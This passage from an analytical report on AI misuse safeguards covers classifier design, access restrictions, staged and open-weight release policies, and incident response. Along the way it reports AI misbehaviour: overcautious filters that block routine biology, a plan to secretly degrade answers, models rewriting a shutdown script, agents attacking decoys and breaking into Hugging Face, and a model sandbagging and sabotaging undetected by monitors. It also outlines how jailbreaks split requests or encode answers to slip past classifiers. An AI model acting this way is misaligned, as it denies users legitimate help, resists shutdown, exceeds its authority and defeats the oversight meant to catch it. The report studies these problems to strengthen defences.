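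When a filter is narrowed to one field, its remaining errors fall mostly on people who work in that field. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. If 1 million of 100 million requests were biology questions, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of them would block 50,000, and the company could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 0.05% across all requests.

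### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, train their classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, the list might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests that cover every item on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise some with known jailbreaks, and use a model to generate more attacks. They also add harmless requests from other sources so that the classifier learns what normal use looks like. If a new danger appears, the developer can rewrite the list and generate new training data.

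As the model generates an answer, the output classifier estimates at each token (a word or piece of a word) the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. It stops the answer if the estimate passes a set limit.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. No submitted jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. Many of the best attempts exploited the automated grading, for example by producing very long answers that mentioned enough of the expected terms to score points.

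However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical to deploy. The researchers then built a more lenient version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A similar version with the prototype's broader constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic. The strongest human testing was therefore done on a different system from the one with the lowest refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later acknowledged that one universal jailbreak had emerged in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

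### The 2026 successor

Further attacks revealed a weakness in checking questions and answers separately. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking fragments, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This made attacks harder but increased the computation the safeguards required by 50%.

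Screening all traffic with a linear probe reduces the computation needed. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal activity as it writes, so the model has already done most of the computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, a stronger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

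Training the probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to judge every token. Two texts may share a harmless opening and differ only at the end. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the errors:

training error = Σ wₜ × errorₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(zₜ)

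Here zₜ is the averaged score at token t, and a high score indicates harm. A low score on the harmless opening adds almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm adds a large one.

Red-teamers attacked four designs. The table counts high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

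| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

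The clearest result is the drop in extra computing, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% for the final design, down from 23.7%. The evidence on robustness is more limited. At the old design's rate, testing would have found about four weaknesses in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps.

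Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is a drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The study that measured the 0.05% rate also measured 0.073% for the old design, a drop of about a third.

No red-teamer in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final design. Experts outside the programme did find some for the design that follows a small classifier with a stronger one, using automated tools and great effort. The disguises used to get past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to an attacker. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues take the difference between the two disguises as a warning that attackers could find one that weakens the model less.

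### When two layers are better than one

The chance that a grave request gets past two layers is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each of two classifier layers misses 10% of grave requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If both miss the same requests, together they still miss 10%, and the second layer adds no protection. If the second layer misses half of what gets past the first, together they miss 5%.

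Layers that work in different ways are more likely to make different errors. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. But the test used past attacks, and someone who knows about both layers will look for a request that defeats both, as a successful universal jailbreak does.

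The effect on harmless users depends on how the developer combines the layers. If either layer can block a request and each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, up to 0.2% of harmless requests are blocked. If both layers must flag a request to block it, false positives fall, but two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests miss 19% together. Anthropic avoids most of these extra misses by making the first stage, a probe, very sensitive. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which refused fewer than one in 100.

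### The precautionary measures for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made these classifiers part of its formal safety policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier models had the baseline, ASL-2, which included training to refuse requests for help with weapons. The next level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

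Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Since the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, it applied them as a precaution and reserved the right to remove them. It also wanted practice with the new safeguards before a model certainly required them.

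The live classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used the offline monitoring, ran a bug bounty, and watched public forums and black markets where people trade jailbreaks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the filters. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, stealing them under this limit would take a long time, which gives staff a chance to notice.

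The precaution is easy to defend because it is so narrow. If Opus 4 turned out to be harmless, Anthropic would have lost some computing power and blocked a small number of legitimate questions, whereas waiting for proof could have been far worse if the model was dangerous. But Anthropic also judged for itself whether the protections were good enough. It concluded that they could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, although its own testing had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which it says it knew how to fix.

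Anthropic's blocking classifiers for harmful chemistry and biology began as a temporary measure but became permanent. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, it has used them on all its recent frontier models.

### Claude Fable 5 and the question about protein

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader classifiers, which covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user received a notice. An answer from a weaker model is usually better than a refusal, so users lose less when a classifier flags a harmless request.

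Anthropic said it blocked most of biology because it was now worried about well-resourced groups as well as novices, and because the model had become better at real scientific work. On one task, predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, the model beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Developing a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

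The cyber filters held up well in early tests. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Silicon Canals reported that the biology filters diverted routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. A reporter asked "What is protein?" for Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* and got the weaker model. According to Fortune (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

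Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The 0.05% figure for the earlier classifiers counts single requests, so the two rates are hard to compare. If a session contains 20 requests, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the earlier rate. Both figures include correct blocks, so neither measures how often the filters blocked biologists doing legitimate work.

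### The hidden limits on AI development

The angriest reaction was to a safeguard that users could not see. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would help other companies build powerful models without adequate protection, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It therefore planned to give less effective answers to a narrow set of requests about developing frontier models, without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the original text, which listed methods such as altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity.

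Hiding a safeguard prevents people who test its limits from knowing when they reach them, but it also keeps harmless users from knowing when it affects them. Those users may blame their own work for a bad result, and they cannot report the safeguard's error. Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that secretly makes itself less capable "categorically misaligned". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argues that one misplaced measure can discredit an otherwise comprehensive safety policy.

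Anthropic backed down within 48 hours. It now visibly routes flagged requests about AI development to an Opus model, as it does other flagged requests. The quick reversal suggests that the safeguard never depended on secrecy.

Even visible filters made Fable 5 harder for outsiders to examine. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days. Safeguards against misuse can therefore weaken outside scrutiny unless the developer gives evaluators separate access.

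### What changed after the launch

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a new biology classifier. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 still cannot be used for professional biology or drug development.

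The 85% is relative to launch, when Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology questions, so roughly 15% of them may still go to the weaker model. These probably come mostly from professionals, for whom the improvement is much smaller than 85%.

Other models have followed a similar course. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 diverts cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model keeps additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Neither fact gives a false-positive rate for working biologists, which is the number they would most want to know.

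### Lost research and prevented harm

Supporters of broad filters can point to real cases. Leong summarises five that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In one, a user linked to a military research institute asked for a draft of a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and a classifier flagged the request. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says such users ask for specialised help with one step at a time and rarely ask for a weapon outright. A filter that detects only obvious weapons requests would miss them.

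These cases show that classifiers can find worrying requests, but not that they prevented an attack. Some of the research may have been legitimate, and Anthropic withheld the scientists' names partly for that reason. After Claude refused, the user in the virus case tried to access less restricted models.

Because dangerous and useful work overlap in this way, broad filters block both. Researchers grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and, as Anthropic itself points out, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist accuses the company of making strong claims about biological risk with poor public evidence. The biologist also fears that governments could require Fable 5's launch filters on every model, which would slow the search for new treatments.

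The complaint about evidence has some merit. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices, and Anthropic's virus-shell test covers only one step of a long process. But the trial used models from 2025 and did not study well-resourced groups, which are now Anthropic's main reason for the broader filters. Anthropic also has a good argument about timing. If the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone, biologists who still had Opus 4.8 lost nothing by the release. That argument weakens the longer the broad filter stays in place.

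A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. A filter is worth its cost if

q × D > k × c

where q is the chance that a blocked grave request would have led to an attack, D the damage from the attack, k the number of harmless requests blocked for each grave one, and c the average cost of blocking a harmless request. In the earlier example k is about 1,000. Suppose an attack would do €100 billion of damage. If a false positive costs €1, because the user gets a slightly worse answer, the filter is worthwhile when q is above one in 100 million. If it costs €1,000, because a scientist loses days of work, q has to be above one in 100,000.

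With damage this large, even a small q justifies many false positives. But research has rare, extreme outcomes too, and one delayed treatment could do more harm than thousands of minor interruptions. Only attacks that the filter stops should count toward q. If the attacker can get the same help from another model, q is close to zero for that request, but the filter still disrupts the biologist's work just as much.

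## Restricting access to dangerous capabilities

A classifier has to judge a request mostly by its content, but a security engineer testing a server may make the same request as a criminal. Developers can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance who may use a capability, when, and in what form. In 2026 they did this mainly for cybersecurity, where the ability to find flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

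### The options, from mildest to strictest

| Measure | Route to severe harm it closes | Who loses | How the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Attacks that need thousands of attempts or long automated runs | Heavy users | Change a setting |
| Disabled functions | The step from advice to action, such as running code on a live network | People who use the model as an agent | Switch the function back on, or retrain the model if training removed the ability |
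| Trusted access | Misuse by anonymous customers | Honest users who cannot pass the checks | Admit more users, or expel some |
| Staged release | Faults that testers missed and that would otherwise reach everyone at once | Users in the later groups | Widen the release, or stop it |
| No open weights | Removal of the safeguards from copies that nobody can recall | Researchers and firms that need to run or alter the model themselves | Publish the weights later |
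| No release | All use by outsiders | All customers, including defenders | Release the model later |

Usage limits make it harder to get past safeguards by trying repeatedly. If a jailbreak works once in 1,000 tries, someone with 100 tries has about a 10% chance of success, while someone with 10,000 is almost certain to succeed. But an attacker can open a hundred accounts, so a limit per account does little unless the developer also checks who is behind each one. Limits can also depend on an account's history. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

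Disabling a function can mean removing a tool, such as the web browser, or training the model so that it lacks the skill. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report from December 2026. A model that lacks a skill can't use it to help defenders either, and no setting can restore it. But the restriction stays in place when somebody downloads the weights, at least until they train the skill back in.

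### Trusted access for security work

Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, is partly a response to filters that wrongly block legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates on the leading models. In August 2026, OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers.

Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer layer of cyber filters. They can use it to review code, analyse malicious software, investigate break-ins and check that a repair works. Because of its training, the model can still refuse some requests that would help attackers as much as defenders, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work to customers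 who simulate attacks and build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). GPT-5.6-Cyber, the first model in the new tier, reached OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity but not Critical.

OpenAI reasons that few people need the stronger tier. In *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, which describes an earlier form of the programme, the company says the milder version can handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. More specialised access becomes relevant when the model still refuses authorised work, such as penetration testing, where a client pays experts to break into its own systems.

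The two tiers performed very differently on a set of difficult hacking requests. Sol succeeded 1.5% of the time and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%, according to CyberScoop. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation and may reflect willingness to answer as well as skill. Either way, somebody who enters the Red tier under false pretences gets much more help with hacking.

SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI checks identities, requires secure accounts, limits what customers may use the models for and monitors what they do. These measures reduce the risk from each customer, but the total risk also depends on the number of customers. Suppose each customer independently has a 0.1% chance per year of a breach, meaning that it loses control of an account or employs someone who abuses it. The chance of at least one breach is then about 1% a year with ten customers and about 95% with 3,000. The Vanguard USA's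 *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Most breaches would probably do little damage, since the company can close the account once it notices. But a programme of that size cannot rely on vetting alone, and its most dangerous model should go to far fewer people than its least dangerous one.

Vetting customers also does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest one. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, which succeeded GPT-5.6-Cyber in November, partly in a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. The new model has to check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

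Restricting access harms defenders who cannot get in. A bank has a security department and a lawyer to fill in the forms, but a volunteer who maintains software used by thousands of banks may have neither. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers inside the programme also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This disadvantage grows as open models improve.

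Other companies have similar programmes. Google's Fairwind gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's Glasswing gives vetted users capabilities that its public models might block, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Developers can limit who can use a model (trusted access), and they can release it to a small group first and add others if nothing goes wrong (staged release). OpenAI used both for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity.

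The rating rested on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Since the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

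OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September 2026 and released the model broadly two days later. It had already delayed parts of the work for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It held back only the model's most advanced cyber functions, which it gave to a small group of testers and planned to offer next to users in Daybreak Blue.

This arrangement is safe only if the public version withholds the dangerous functions. On OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra answered the other 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for suspicious behaviour across conversations.

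The evidence on unauthorised actions by the model is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, along with "honeypots", decoy targets that a model might attack instead of doing its work. Without its usual safeguards, Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Yet in the AI Security Institute's September test, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol. The two tests put the models in different situations, so neither result invalidates the other. Together they show that good behaviour in one scenario is a poor predictor of behaviour in another, and therefore a weak basis for releasing a model with critical abilities.

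OpenAI's backup is a set of monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious activity. *Safety overview* (2026) says that OpenAI applies them to all outside use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI has mostly seen this behaviour under instruction, and its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules. But the monitors are meant for cases where the model does not behave as expected, and they have become less reliable as the model has become more capable.

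### GPT-6 Cyber and what a small first stage can teach

OpenAI released Astra to the public with some functions withheld, but it restricted GPT-6 Cyber further. When it introduced that model on 5 November 2026, it gave access only to a few approved customers in Daybreak Red. It planned to extend access to the whole Red tier over the following weeks.

The company said that researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. In a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, they had developed less than a fifth as many Linux exploits. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch, or about $1,300 per flaw. An attacker would still need ordinary access to a machine before using one of these exploits. But at that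 price, a criminal group that has already stolen an employee's password could afford to look for a way to take over the rest of the computer.

Anthropic had also limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026. In all these cases, the developer can watch a small group closely and correct faults before more people encounter them. A small group is much more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If 50 customers send 1,000 requests each and nothing goes wrong, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.006% on the failure rate. At that rate, 100 million requests a day could still produce about 6,000 failures.

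A release stage limited to vetted defenders reveals even less about misuse, because the developer has kept attackers out. It can show that the model stays within its instructions for honest users, or that the filters interrupt too much legitimate work, but not how well the safeguards would resist a determined criminal. A first month without incidents is therefore a poor reason to open access to the public unless red-teamers were attacking the model during that month.

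### Keeping a model back altogether

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model strayed from its instructions too often in internal tests. Trusted access would not have solved this, since a model can exceed its authority even when its user is a reputable hospital.

The decision disrupted customers relatively little, because they could still use GPT-6 Astra and missed out only on the improvement. It was also easy to reverse or replace, and by December the AI Security Institute was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suspending a model after release, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, is more disruptive because customers may already have built products on it.

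A model that no customer can use can still cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so a ban on release would not have stopped them. Someone might also steal the weights. Withholding a model prevents harm through customer use, but the developer still has to secure the laboratory.

### Why open weights need a stricter test

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer repair or recall the copies. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

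expected attacks = attacks per year × years until someone can stop them

Suppose a fault in a model would lead to 0.01 severe attacks per year. If the developer repairs the fault within two weeks, the expected number of attacks is about 0.0004. If the weights are public and the copies remain useful to attackers for three years, the expected number is 0.03, or 78 times as many. For the open release to carry the same total risk, its yearly risk would have to be 1/78 as large. The real ratio could be larger, because attackers learn to get more out of a model over time, or smaller, because defences improve.

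Testing the hosted version of a model can also give a false picture of the downloaded version. In November 2026 the research organisation Concordia AI published an evaluation, commissioned by the Chinese company DeepSeek, of one of DeepSeek's models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and 40% without them. DeepSeek's servers apply the filters, so people who download the model get the unfiltered version. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

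### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, about a week after that evaluation, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company says it will continue to publish weights, but the policy requires separate approval for releasing a model as a download and as a hosted service.

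The Chinese journalist 程 (2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the most advanced models from any developer, including those available only as a service. It then assigns the new model to one of three levels.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
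| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the most advanced models | Yes, after an analysis of the company's "red lines", with effective safeguards and the approval of its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the most advanced models | Only if the analysis finds a safety margin below the red lines, which the company records internally |

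TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a model a separate level in each area of risk. This prevents a good average from hiding a severe danger. A model that trails its rivals in mathematics, writing and programming would still be in L3 for chemistry if it were the best in the world at planning a chemical attack.

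For each area, DeepSeek's staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that kind of release reduce the danger enough. They must test every model they are considering releasing for download without the filters that protect the hosted service. For an L2 model, they must also prefer safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing it in stages. Releasing weights in stages is of limited use, however, because if DeepSeek gave them to ten laboratories first, it would have to trust all ten not to leak them.

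If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). With each model, the company must publish a statement that summarises the test results and explains the decision to release it.

This is a considerable change for the Chinese industry. SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian report, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety tests for only 3.6% of them.

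The policy nevertheless has a serious weakness, because its levels are relative. A model enters L3 by matching the most advanced models of the day. A year later, when those models have improved and open ones have caught up, the same model could count as L1, even if it would help a poisoner just as much as before. And if a careless competitor publishes a dangerous model, every slightly weaker model moves into the level with the fewest requirements. DeepSeek appears to recognise part of this problem, because its risk estimates must record the cumulative contribution of releases as well as the marginal one. Staff should therefore notice if many small increases in risk add up to a large one. But an L1 model does not need the committee's approval, so it is unclear who would act on that finding.

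The red lines are meant to serve as the absolute standard, but DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. The company sets no numerical limit and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so an outsider could learn that a margin exists without learning how wide it is.

The tests without filters may also understate the danger, because they only show how the model behaves as DeepSeek built it. Someone with the weights could train it to be more dangerous. OpenAI tested this risk with gpt-oss by training the model to be as dangerous as possible. A policy for open weights should include that step, at least for models in L2 and L3.

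### When rivals release anyway

Critics of restrictions say that they achieve little once a competitor offers the same capability without them. For misuse, one can express the argument as

risk removed = R × (1 − s)

where R is the risk of misuse that the model would create if it were the only one of its kind, and s is the share of attackers who could do equally well with another model. If nobody else has a comparable model, s is zero and withholding it removes the whole risk. If nine attackers in ten could simply switch, it removes a tenth, while honest users lose the model's benefits.

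Several policies follow this reasoning, including DeepSeek's L1. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, subject to the conditions described earlier. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) in effect exempts a model from its rules on protecting unreleased weights if a stronger model is already available for download. This exemption is easy to defend because a thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one he could download for free.

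In February 2026 Anthropic applied the argument to development as well as release. It dropped the unconditional pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a case for the change. A pause is most useful against misuse when the company that pauses is ahead, because attackers then have no comparable system to use instead. A pause by a company in third place would hardly hinder them, and the company would lose customers and influence to firms that may be less careful. Companies that no longer think a pledge is sensible may also break it at the worst moment, and it is arguably better for them to say so beforehand.

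The argument is much weaker for malfunctions. Suppose that four companies each have a 1% chance per year of causing a severe accident with a model they do not fully control. The chance of at least one accident is about 3.9%. If one company stops, it falls to about 3.0%, even if the other three continue. A condition about competitive position is therefore reasonable in a rule on misuse but not in a rule on loss of control, unless the company can show that its rivals would take over the same work more dangerously.

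The condition is also hard to apply. Companies keep their best models secret for months, so none knows exactly how far ahead it is, and each has a reason to believe its lead is too small to justify stopping. If every company reasoned this way, the leader, whose pause would do the most good, would never pause.

Anthropic has continued to delay work voluntarily since its unconditional pledge ended. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for better safeguards. But without the pledge, outsiders can no longer predict when the company will pause, or object that it has broken its word if it doesn't.

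### What delay gives defenders

Even if rivals eventually catch up, the months before they do can be valuable. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, the company argues for putting its models in the hands of trusted defenders before attackers can use similar ones on a large scale. If defenders repair a share r of the known flaws each month, the number left after t months is

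N × (1 − r)ᵗ

where N is the number at the start. The AI Security Institute's comparison put GLM-5.2, a leading open model, four to seven months behind similar closed ones on cyber tasks. The table shows how many of 1,000 flaws would remain if attackers had to wait that long, with invented rates of repair.

| Share repaired each month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 815 | 698 |
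| 20% | 410 | 210 |
| 40% | 130 | 28 |

The speed of repair matters more here than the length of the delay. Defenders who repair 40% of the remaining flaws each month are better off after four months than those who repair 20% are after seven. A company that delays a release without helping anyone repair flaws wastes much of the time it gained.

GPT-6 Cyber offers some evidence that defenders can use a head start. According to CyberScoop's November report, OpenAI notified the software's maintainers of all the vulnerabilities it disclosed with the launch, including those in Firefox and Linux, and the maintainers have been able to patch them. The company also says it uses a significant amount of its computing power to find and repair flaws in open-source software for free. But a repair protects only the computers whose owners install it. Factories and hospitals may run old software for years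 because an update could interrupt a machine they depend on. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

Trusted access can be better than complete secrecy because it lets defenders use a model before attackers can. If OpenAI had kept GPT-6 Cyber secret, the model would have helped neither attackers nor the people who maintain Firefox. Delaying wider release is useful when defenders have access in the meantime, because it gives them a head start.

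Delaying access to dangerous capabilities helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but developing a vaccine, testing it and giving it to millions of people takes far longer, and researchers have to know which disease to prepare for. A delay of four to seven months might be enough to improve the screening of DNA orders, but probably not to protect a population against an engineered virus. Restrictions on the most dangerous biological capabilities may therefore have to last much longer than they do for software flaws.

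### Who should decide on access

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to restrict access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's own leadership. At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the riskier open releases. 刘 reports that its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it invites outside experts when necessary. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who run the safety evaluations must be independent of those who manage releases. This rule is sensible, but both groups still work for a company that benefits from the release.

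Commercial interests also affect who gets access. Shao reports that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase sales to businesses. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI security to reach $51.3 billion in 2026. A company that both vets defenders and sells to them has much more reason to admit large customers quickly than to spend time vetting a volunteer who maintains a small but essential piece of software, even if the volunteer's access would prevent more harm.

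Governments could decide who gets access instead of companies. They may know about threats that a company can't see, and they answer to people who bear the risk without using the product. There is a precedent, since OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 had government approval. But governments have their own interests in cybersecurity. A government's intelligence services may want to use a flaw that its hospitals need fixed, and it may give its own agencies and allies access before others. Officials in one country would also be deciding what tools a bank or power station in another could use to defend itself.

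Approval would also need to be fast. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing its rating, and a year-long approval process would take longer than open models need to catch up. A regulator could grant a small group provisional access within days and review that access after a fixed period.

Responsibility for restricting access to AI could be divided as it is in medicine, where a drug company tests its product, a public authority decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the company doesn't choose which doctors may prescribe it. AI developers would measure what a model can do, and outside testers would check the results. A public body would decide how much risk is acceptable and set the qualifications for trusted access, and people who are turned down could appeal. Developers would keep the power to suspend an account or a model immediately, since they are the first to see an attack.

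## Triage and response after release

Some faults and harmful requests get past every filter and access rule. The damage then depends on how soon the developer notices, how seriously its staff take the first signs, and how much they can still undo. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026. It began in an internal test, but the response followed the same steps as it would for a released product.

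### From a report to a closed case

Suppose a customer reports that an AI email assistant sent her files to a stranger after opening a message with hidden instructions. Staff first check the report by reproducing the fault on a test account. They rate its severity, which determines who works on it and how soon. To contain the harm, they might stop the assistant from sending attachments. They notify the customers whose files leaked and any authority the law specifies. Engineers repair the fault and confirm that the original attack no longer works. Finally, staff review why their tests missed the fault and what slowed the response.

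With a grave report, containment should often come before the check is complete. It is worth acting at once if

p × D > C

where p is the chance that the report is genuine, D the damage that would occur while staff check it, and C the cost of containment. If a shutdown costs €50,000 and the damage could reach €50 million, a chance of one in 1,000 is enough.

Severity ratings also keep serious reports from waiting behind minor ones. If a team checks 50 reports a day in order of arrival and has a backlog of 500, it takes ten days to reach a new report. Sorting by severity moves a serious report to the top, but only if someone rates it correctly on a first, hurried reading.

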